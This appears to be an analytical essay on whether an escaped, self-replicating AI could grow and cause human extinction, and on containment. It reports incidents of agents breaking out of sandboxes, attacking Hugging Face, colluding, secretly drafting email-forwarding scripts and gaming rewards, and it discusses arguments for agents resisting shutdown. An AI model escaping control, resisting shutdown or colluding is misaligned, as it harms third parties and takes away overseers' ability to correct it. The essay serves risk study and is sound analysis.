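# Whether a harmful AI system released into the world could spread, grow and destroy humanity, and which early controls could prevent it

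## What it would mean for an AI system to escape, spread and grow

AI safety researchers have worried for some years that an AI system could start running outside anyone's control, copy itself, gather money and computing power, and become harder to stop over time. Some think that one such system could cause human extinction. Others expect something closer to a severe computer virus, expensive but containable, and others think the real danger from AI lies elsewhere. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how large these systems are, what hardware they need and how quickly defenders could find them.

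### What a working copy needs

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Engineers train it, first on vast quantities of text and then on particular tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and each copy has the same abilities. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control and let customers use the models over the internet. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

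On its own, a model only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal, for instance by browsing the web, running code or reading email. The software that connects them is called the harness (older papers call it scaffolding). *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model and harness work together. The harness sends the model a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and a description of the available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then names an action. The harness carries out that action on a computer and adds the result to a record that the model reads before choosing its next action. This loop repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck. In a simple agent of this kind, everything learned during the task is kept in that record,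 and the model's weights don't change.

A working copy needs the weights, a machine able to run them, a harness, and some instructions or goal to start from. Copying the weights is the difficult part. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that an attacker would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine, and that defenders would very probably notice.

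A harness can avoid this problem by calling a model over the internet instead of carrying the weights with it. One test task from Kinniment's team was to write this type of agent using OpenAI's service. Such a copy is small and easy to install almost anywhere, but it stops working as soon as the company closes the account, so it hasn't really left the company's control.

### Released by accident or on purpose

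A harmful system could get loose in two ways. In the accidental case, the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This requires no malice. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) compares such systems to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish as it was spoken, not as it was meant. For example, an agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan.

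Training can produce this behaviour without anyone noticing. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind much recent progress. A model attempts a task hundreds of times while a program checks its answers, and training reinforces every approach that led to a correct answer. Because the program checks only the final answer, an approach that reached it by cheating is reinforced as much as one that solved the problem honestly.

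In a deliberate release, a person takes a model whose weights are public, leaked or stolen, perhaps trains it further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and releases it with instructions to spread. At first the system does what its releaser wants, so it isn't misaligned with that person. It becomes a rogue AI, a system outside the control of any person or organisation, once the releaser can no longer control it either.

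Accidental escape and deliberate release call for different evidence. Anyone who fears an accidental escape has to explain why a system would spread when nobody asked it to, and how it would get past its developer. Someone who releases a system deliberately supplies the motive and the weights, but can only use models whose weights they can obtain.

Misalignment alone does not put a system out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safety measures might still control a system with the wrong aims. Much of the work on early controls depends on that possibility.

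### Breaking in, breaking out, and getting away

During 2026 the news used words like "escape" and "rogue" for several different events. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguished four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. On 9 October he judged that the first two had already happened and that the others were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

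Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. Breaking out means getting out of a sandbox, the closed computing environment in which a developer tests a system. Either can happen without the other. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, from early August, counted only one break-out among the incidents then public. In that incident, which happened at OpenAI in July, agents left a test environment and also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other incidents, testers had given the models internet access, sometimes by mistake, and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations without breaking out. A few days later, a security firm reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a sandbox but attacked nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet*.

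Full escape would go further. A working copy would be running on machines that its developer cannot reach, so switching off the original would not stop it. The system might copy its own weights out of its developer's computers, which is called self-exfiltration, or a thief might copy them. The July agents did not get this far. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, bought no computing power, and stopped when OpenAI began shutting down their runs.

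An AI system can infiltrate an organisation without escaping, by misusing access the organisation has given it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) relates this to the old problem of untrustworthy employees. Organisations are giving AI tools work that people used to do, but specialists who guard against human insiders have had almost no contact with the people building AI. Measures that stop a system's weights from leaving the organisation would not prevent this kind of harm.

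### From worms to autonomous replication

Self-copying software is an old problem. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human input. A botnet is a network of compromised devices working under common direction, often without their owners' knowledge. The two often go together because a worm is one way to assemble a botnet. Discussing AI, O'Reilly said that malicious software "has been moving copies of itself around for decades" and that only the use of a language model is new.

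The novelty could still matter. An ordinary worm repeats whatever method its author built into it, and once defenders have fixed the flaw it depends on, it can infect no more of the machines they have fixed. An agent could look for a different flaw. Kinniment and colleagues put this ability into their definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term from which most later work on the subject descends. They worked at the organisation now called METR, then ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the proposal to July 2023. On the definition in Kinniment and colleagues, a system has the capability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

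- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and switch to another.

The team deliberately left self-exfiltration off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights, since the system would then not need to break out. Anthropic later used a variant that put more weight on attack and covered exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving while nobody intervenes to stop the model.

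The 2023 results are out of date, but they show how the field first approached the question. The team built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, most of them well short of real replication. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to installing an open-source model on a rented server and stealing a consenting student's login with a fake email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent took more than a hundred actions on the email task but had researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the student. The team concluded that the agents were far from capable of replicating in the wild. It also warned that the tests set no upper limit on what the same models could do with a better harness or further training, and that it could not rule out that the next generation would be able to replicate.

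### Three kinds of growth

When people say that an escaped system would "grow", they may mean any of three things, which don't have to happen together.

The simplest kind of growth is in the number of copies. More machines run the same model, and each copy is exactly as able as the last. Many copies can do damage without becoming more capable. Kinniment and colleagues mention blackmail, manipulation and paying people to commit crimes as low-tech harms that a large population could carry out on a huge scale. The roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident are not an example of this kind of growth, because they were instances in an evaluation that OpenAI was running.

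An AI system grows in resources when it gains more money, computing power or access to other people's systems. ITWeb reports a proposal from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley that a self-sustaining agent would need to earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet to which it has the keys, buy its own computing power, and replicate in order to persist. ITWeb argues that no research problem stands in the way, because anyone can already buy each of these pieces. That conclusion seems premature, because the availability of the pieces does not show that an agent could keep them all working for months while banks, cloud companies and the police try to cut it off.

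Growth in capability means the system itself gets better at tasks. It might train its weights further, write itself a better harness, or build a stronger successor. When AI systems build better AI systems, which then make further improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement. This is the most contested kind of growth, and the one that would most distinguish an escaped AI from earlier computer worms.

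Each kind of growth can contribute to the others. Copies can earn money and use it to rent machines for more copies or for training, and a more capable system might do all of this better. Whether this cycle would sustain itself is an empirical question. A population of copies can grow for a while and then run out of money or of machines to break into.

### How much control is lost

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions with the broadest consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that a system operate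 outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's live database against explicit instructions arguably meets the European definition, but it does not meet the report's because regaining control was easy.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also sets a low but precise bar. Under its definition, an agent has lost control when it takes an action its operator did not authorise, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The paper's definition excludes bad intentions that have no effect, so this incident was a near miss. The same month, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist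 at Berkeley, said that significant loss of control events were already happening. His claim is true only under the looser definitions.

To get past this, Stix and colleagues proposed degrees, which depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
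- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The July attack on Hugging Face was a deviation, unless its cost turns out to exceed that figure.

The scheme is rougher than its chart suggests. The team reviewed 130 works but found only 12 passages that described a loss of control concretely enough for a cost estimate, and four of those ended in extinction. The team also used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the plotted cases cannot show whether the two ever differ. The middle degree is also very broad, covering both a two-billion-dollar computer outage and a pandemic that kills millions, as long as people can eventually contain it. Someone who calls an escaped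 AI "containable" could therefore mean harm on either scale.

### The questions that decide it

Whether one escaped system could reach the strict degree depends on five questions. The answers are related, since a more capable system would presumably be better at copying itself and at staying hidden. Not every scenario involves all five questions. If a person releases a system on purpose, the question about motive is already settled, and an infiltrator might do great harm without copying itself.

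1. Can it copy itself? It would have to obtain the weights, find a machine that can run them and start a working agent there, with no human help. When Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025, they found two studies of this ability, pointing in opposite directions.
2. Would the copies outnumber the losses? Defenders will shut some copies down and others will fail or run out of money, so a population grows only while new copies appear faster than old ones disappear.
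3. Would it try? A system may be able to spread and have no tendency to do so, or may spread only as a side effect of some narrower task.
4. Could it become more capable after escaping, with whatever hardware and money it can get, while people are looking for it?
5. Could it kill everyone, or would people still be able to stop it once they had understood what was happening?

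## The case that one bad system could end in human extinction

The argument that a single AI system could kill everyone took shape over several decades, and different people contributed different parts. None of them set it out in exactly these steps, but put together it runs as follows:

1. People build an AI system capable enough to help improve AI systems, including itself.
2. The system has aims its developers did not intend, or somebody gives it destructive aims on purpose.
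3. Those aims, whatever they are, give it reason to stay running, gather resources and stop people from changing it.
4. It gets onto computers where nobody who wants to switch it off can do so.
5. It becomes far more capable than people, faster than they can respond.
6. In pursuing its aims it kills everyone, either as a side effect or because people are in its way.
7. Nobody stops it in time, and humanity gets no second attempt.

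### From Good's machine to a seed

The idea of runaway improvement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers have worried mostly about whether that condition would hold. Good was more hopeful, and also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted in organism.earth's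 *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for the danger longer than almost anyone, started with a much less capable machine than Good, whose machine already surpassed everyone. Yudkowsky (1999) said that he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. LessWrong's *Seed AI* explains that such a program might begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond over many rewrites. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives a reason to expect this. Evolution has no foresight, and it built most of the human brain before general intelligence existed to help, whereas an AI system with any intelligence at all could use that intelligence to build more.

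Today's systems don't fit the original picture well, because nobody can read and edit a language model's weights like an ordinary program. The modern equivalent of a seed is a model that can do AI research and help train a stronger successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. But the work happens inside companies with enormous data centres, so a model that escaped might be less able to improve itself than one that stayed.

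In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern machine learning, started from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so computers could in principle reach human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would surpass people, because copies on many machines can pool what each has learned and computers can read far more than anyone could. If both hold, he claimed, people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues its own goals, and it could behave in catastrophically harmful ways unless those goals reliably protected human well-being.

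Bengio described two ways people might come to build such a system. Armies and companies might give their AI systems more autonomy to beat their rivals, or somebody might build a harmful system deliberately. He argued that once the method was public and the hardware cheap enough, one or a few genocidal people would be sufficient. He expected that a rogue AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, would not require huge capital and expertise and could destroy more than one city or region. He also said that the AI systems of the time were not powerful enough for this.

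### Why almost any aim could lead to the same behaviour

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) offered an explanation of how a system built for something dull could threaten everyone. He began with what he called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a system would not come to care about people merely by being very intelligent. He then argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they are useful for achieving something else.

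The usual illustration is a system that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible. There will be fewer paperclips if somebody destroys the system or changes its aim, so it has reason to protect itself and resist retraining. It also has reason to acquire money, machines and energy, because with more of them it could make more paperclips. The same reasoning applies to a system that aims to cure a disease or win a lawsuit.

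An AI agent can have reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and no chance if somebody switches it off. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off, the agent has an 81% chance of finishing. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so an agent whose only goal is to finish has reason to disable it.

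People could get in the way of the AI's goal, and they use land, energy and materials that it could use itself. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Bengio gives the example of an AI asked to fix climate change. It designs a virus that decimates the human population, because people are the main obstacle and the instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm.

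Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and protect their goals "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers might be able to counteract these tendencies. For example, an agent that also cared about obeying its operators could lose more than it gained by disabling its off switch. Pessimists reply that nobody knows how to make training reliably produce such an agent.

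The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test whether Bostrom's conclusion follows. He imagined an agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted. But he concluded that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival, improve its own intelligence or acquire resources. One reply is that his models contain little that resembles the actions on Bostrom's list, and that the point of instrumental goals is to get into a better position for later choices.

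Random desires are probably a poor guide to trained systems. Companies train agents to finish long tasks, and money, access and time help with many of them. But a system that aims only to answer one question within a fixed budget gains little from taking over a data centre. The argument is therefore much stronger for open-ended aims that reach far into the future than for narrow ones.

The risk also depends on how consistently a system pursues its aims. Amodei has said that pessimists make a "hidden assumption" that AI systems would focus monomaniacally on a single narrow goal. A contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay where he said this, objected that pessimists had argued carefully for this conclusion. Either way, it has to hold for systems that people actually train. A system with many weak and conflicting tendencies might do harm without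 ever pursuing a plan that ends in everyone's death.

### Why growth might be hard to predict

People who accept the argument usually add that nobody would see the dangerous stage coming, partly because developers train models rather than design them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this to growing something, and they expect the models' aims to resemble the intended ones only loosely. Amodei is much more optimistic about the outcome, but in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wrote that people understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models. Good had made a related point about later generations of machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design. He declined to guess what principles the designing machines would use.

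Abilities can also appear suddenly even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If escaping and setting up elsewhere takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, which makes the jump less sharp, but a test of the weaker agent could still give very little warning about the stronger one.

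Self-improvement could have a threshold too, so two systems that look almost alike could develop very differently. If each round of improvement makes possible another round nine-tenths as large, the total gain approaches ten times the first round. If each round is slightly larger than the one before, the gains keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of computing power.

This shows how an explosion could happen but gives no reason to think real systems are near the threshold. Yudkowsky's own *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Anders Sandberg, who reviewed models of technological acceleration in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) takes the prospect seriously but also analyses limits on computation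 that would restrict it.

The argument's most distinctive claim is that there may be no second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, as when a bridge collapses and later bridges are built better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure of a superintelligent system would kill the people who might have learned from it. Experiments on weaker systems help only if the results also apply to stronger ones. A system may behave well because it cannot escape, and its behaviour would then be little evidence of how a successor that can escape would behave.

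Amodei disagrees about how much people can learn beforehand. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. He thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. The incidents of 2026 lend his view some support, since developers saw bad behaviour by capable agents and nobody died. Nobody yet knows whether the same fixes would work on a much more capable system.

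### Amodei's warning about the internet

The best-known recent warning concerns an earlier stage of this route. On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that in 6–12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He mentioned possible damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to keep increasing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. He described this as "my worry" about what a swarm could do, which is a weaker claim than predicting that one will do it.

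Amodei's reasoning starts from OpenAI's July incident. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments that might help the others. Amodei asks what a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could do.

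Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, he described one way an AI catastrophe could begin. A system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's machines, where its developer could not unplug it, and then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

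The weakest part of Amodei's warning is its claim about "the entire internet." Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few specifics and that the July agents were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs across so many networks and technologies that a single takeover is hard to picture. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security firm, described a threat that is much easier to believe and would still be serious. He thought swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

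Even the full version would not cause human extinction. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is a bounded loss of control. That is more than a hundred times their threshold, but people could eventually contain it. To cause extinction, the swarm would have to become much more capable, survive people's attempts to remove it, and find a way to kill people who can live without the internet.

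### A long chain and many attempts

The argument works only if all seven of its premises are true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. At 50% each, it would be under 1%. A person can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

This arithmetic can also understate the risk. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into more steps and giving each a modest probability. The steps also depend on each other, because a system that is very good at AI research is presumably better at escaping and avoiding defenders too. And extinction could happen in a way these steps don't cover, such as through an AI system that never leaves the company running it.

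Some people close to AI development think the total risk of extinction is high. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes a post in which the AI scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's figure covers every way AI might kill everyone, so the risk from one escaped system should be lower. Both men know these systems well, but there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

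A small chance per system can still add up, because there may be many systems. Bengio expected thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers to tinker with AI code and instructions, and the more powerful results to spread. If each release has a probability *p* of leading to catastrophe, and *n* releases are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each released system independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful system in 1,000 releases is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 3,000 releases, it is about 95%. Cutting the chance per release to 0.01% lowers the chance for 1,000 releases to about 10%.

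The releases would probably not be independent. For example, whether an AI system can improve itself on stolen hardware depends largely on the technology, so it would affect all 1,000 releases at once. The table compares three imaginary cases, in each of which a randomly chosen release has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 releases |
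|---|---|
| Each release has its own independent 0.1% chance | 63% |
| There is a 10% chance that catastrophe is possible at all; if it is, each release has a 1% chance | 10% |
| There is a 0.1% chance that every release would succeed; otherwise none would | 0.1% |

Copies of one model are especially likely to succeed or fail together because they share the same weights and weaknesses. The July agents also influenced one another directly. A thousand copies are therefore much closer to one independent attempt than to a thousand.

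In the middle row of the table, 300 harmless releases would lower the chance that catastrophe is possible at all from 10% to about 0.5%. This evidence would only apply to systems of similar ability, and developers keep releasing stronger ones. The chance that a release causes catastrophe also falls as defenders learn from failed attempts and rises as models improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. That is a good reason not to treat 0.1% as a constant, but it doesn't help estimate the real number.

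### Which premises are empirical

Most of the premises are empirical, but some are far easier to test than others. Researchers can measure whether a model speeds up AI research, look for unintended aims, and check whether agents can copy themselves inside a closed network. The orthogonality thesis, however, is a philosophical claim about which minds are possible, and it could be true even if ordinary training almost never produced a dangerous one. The claim about instrumental goals combines reasoning about agents that pursue their aims consistently with an empirical claim that trained systems will behave like those agents.

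Whether an escaped system could become far more capable, and whether it could then kill everyone, are also factual questions. Nobody can test the whole process, so the evidence has to come from parts of it, such as how much computing power self-improvement needs.

The hardest premise to test is that humanity would get no second chance to control a dangerous AI system. It would look less likely if AI systems escaped in increasingly serious incidents and people contained each one and improved their defences afterwards. But people who hold the premise could reply that those systems were too weak to cause extinction, and that the first one strong enough would leave no time to learn from it.

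## Two views that doubt this route to disaster

Many people who know the field doubt that disaster would happen this way. Some expect an escaped system to be a security problem, possibly a very expensive one, that people would contain as they have contained others. Others think AI could be catastrophic but don't expect the catastrophe to start with an escape. They worry more about a misaligned system that stays on its developer's computers, where it has far more computing power, or about people gradually handing control to AI until they cannot take it back.

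### Why people might contain an escaped system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a detailed case for containment in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and left people in charge. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they argue that a capable system gains power only if somebody gives it permissions, money and access to other systems, or if it takes them from people who have guarded them badly. They think society can prevent most of this, and they rely on that much more than on giving AI systems the right aims.

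Most of their methods come from computer security and safety engineering. One is to give each program only the access it needs. Others are to monitor what systems do, stop them automatically when they cross a safety threshold, and make important actions reversible. They also want the main defences placed at the targets of attacks. Email filters and secure browsers protect people from a fraudulent message whether a criminal or an AI system wrote it, so an escaped agent would have to get past them too.

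Defenders can use AI too, and they have some advantages over attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that automated tools have been better than people at finding security flaws for years. Anyone, including attackers, could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite computer worms, which people countered with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers.

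Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a time when worms were new, and that AI might give it to them again. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. An AI system that finds a flaw doesn't help a hospital if nobody there installs the repair, and Gulf News reports that such organisations can take years to make repairs and add new defences.

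An escaped system would also need somewhere to run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News that things could get out of control if a model kept reappearing in new countries as people shut it down. But he called this "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and very few places could host them. Renting that much hardware would be expensive, and an agent that earned or stole that much money would probably attract the attention of banks and police.

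Thickstun's objection is most convincing for the strongest models, because smaller ones need less hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say open-weight models are only months behind the best. The systems most likely to get loose may therefore be slightly weaker than the ones defenders can use. That gap helps a bank or a large technology company, but not a school without security staff.

### Whether the recent escapes were just carelessness

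Several specialists blame the engineering for the incidents of 2026, which might otherwise seem to count against containment. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia, told Gulf News that the sandboxes had "extremely lax" security and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the attack on Hugging Face negligence.

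A scholar of technology law and ethics makes the same complaint more generally in Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem* (2026). The title refers to a 1983 film in which a teenager starts what he thinks is a video game on a military computer that can launch nuclear missiles. The scholar argues that developers who don't specify what software is forbidden to do should not be surprised when it tries every option that serves its objective. Computer scientists have understood this for decades. The scholar therefore considers "rogue" misleading, because it suggests the companies could have done little to prevent what happened.

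If this is right, better engineering would prevent most escapes. But the carelessness may continue. Homeland Security Newswire cites an Axios report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Most are presumably minor, but if one in 10,000 put an agent beyond its developer's reach, several agents would already have escaped. A system that escapes because of a badly set up test is just as hard to recover as one that escapes through its own skill.

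Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect more carelessness. Companies in many industries, including clothing, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, have competed by neglecting safety. They did so because much of the harm fell on other people, and they stopped once regulation made the companies pay for it. An AI company would likewise pay for only part of the harm if its system escaped.

The same essay gives self-driving cars as a more hopeful example. Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit were less careful and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason. But when a car crashes, people usually know who made it. The victim of an escaped agent might never learn whose model it was, and the person running it might be impossible to find. So the incentives that worked for cars would work less well for escaped agents unless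 regulators could trace incidents to their source.

### How much the case for containment claims

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which they include an agent that escapes and copies itself, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research might show this. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurement settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

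This doesn't make the risk small in the meantime. Astronomers had good reason to keep tracking YR4 while the estimate was 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still think there was a 5% chance of catastrophe, which would justify a great deal of precaution. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

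The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with them more fundamentally. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicts that AI will start improving itself recursively within 2 to 10 years. It expects the resulting models to be so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter. For example, a lack of suitable hardware limits current models, but a much better AI researcher might find a way to run a strong model on less hardware. The case for containment therefore depends heavily on whether an escaped system could improve itself, or whether its developers would have built something far more capable before it escaped.

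The risk also depends on how many failures people can withstand. A LessWrong post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, disputes the claim that a small share of AI systems going rogue is acceptable as long as the others behave. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if defenders can contain each escape, much as banks tolerate some fraud, but it would be far too high if one escape could be decisive.

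### The 2024 debate about autonomous replication

People who worry about catastrophic AI also disagree about whether escape deserves much attention. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), who works at an AI safety centre in Paris, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that escape was getting too little. If renting a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour, an agent that can reliably earn more than that while running on it can pay for itself and save up to start another copy. The number of copies would then grow exponentially for a while, though Segerie thought this growth would probably level off.

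Segerie thought levelling off would not solve the problem, because one surviving copy could restart the spread. Copies that hid well or resisted shutdown would also survive more often, so the population would contain more of them over time. He put a 60% chance on a fully adaptive system setting off a gradual, irreversible loss of control. He did not expect the first systems able to replicate to kill everyone, and he thought people might be able to stop the early, less adaptable ones.

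A commenter under Segerie's post took the opposite view, arguing that escaped systems would live "at the fringes of human society", constantly avoiding people trying to shut them down. To remain a serious threat, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far less computing power. If they spent a lot of money, they would have to deceive the police too. The commenter granted that superintelligent systems could do all this, but thought that systems of roughly human ability would struggle. The commenter was much more worried about the millions of other models that companies would be running on purpose, some possibly misaligned, and using for sensitive work such as AI research.

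Others replied that escaped systems might not need to do their own research if they could steal the companies' results. They might also have more computing power than the companies if they were good enough at hacking into other people's machines. If people decided to slow AI development, law-abiding companies would stop improving their models while escaped systems carried on. One participant estimated only about a 60% chance that humanity would respond to autonomous AI systems by hunting them down.

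The reply about theft is plausible but doesn't justify worrying about moderately capable systems. To steal the weights of the best models, an escaped system would have to carry out a difficult attack on some of the best-defended targets, and it would need more hardware to use them. The point about slowing down is stronger, because even a small population of escaped systems that was harmless while the companies were far ahead could limit people's ability to pause later. But if the world could agree on a slowdown, it might also be able to agree to keep large amounts of computing power away from unknown customers.

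One commenter gave an economic reason why escaped agents might not earn enough. If agents can make money, companies will run agents too, and competition will push down the price of the work they do. Let *w* be what an agent earns in an hour, *c* the cost of running it for an hour, and *h* the extra hourly cost of staying hidden. An escaped agent can pay its way only if

$$w > c + h$$

Competition among legal agents, which don't have to pay *h*, pushes *w* down towards *c*, so an escaped agent of the same ability would run at a loss. But an agent that runs on stolen machines pays little or nothing for them, and one that lives by fraud isn't selling ordinary services. The argument therefore shows why honest work would probably not support a large hidden population, but it applies much less to crime.

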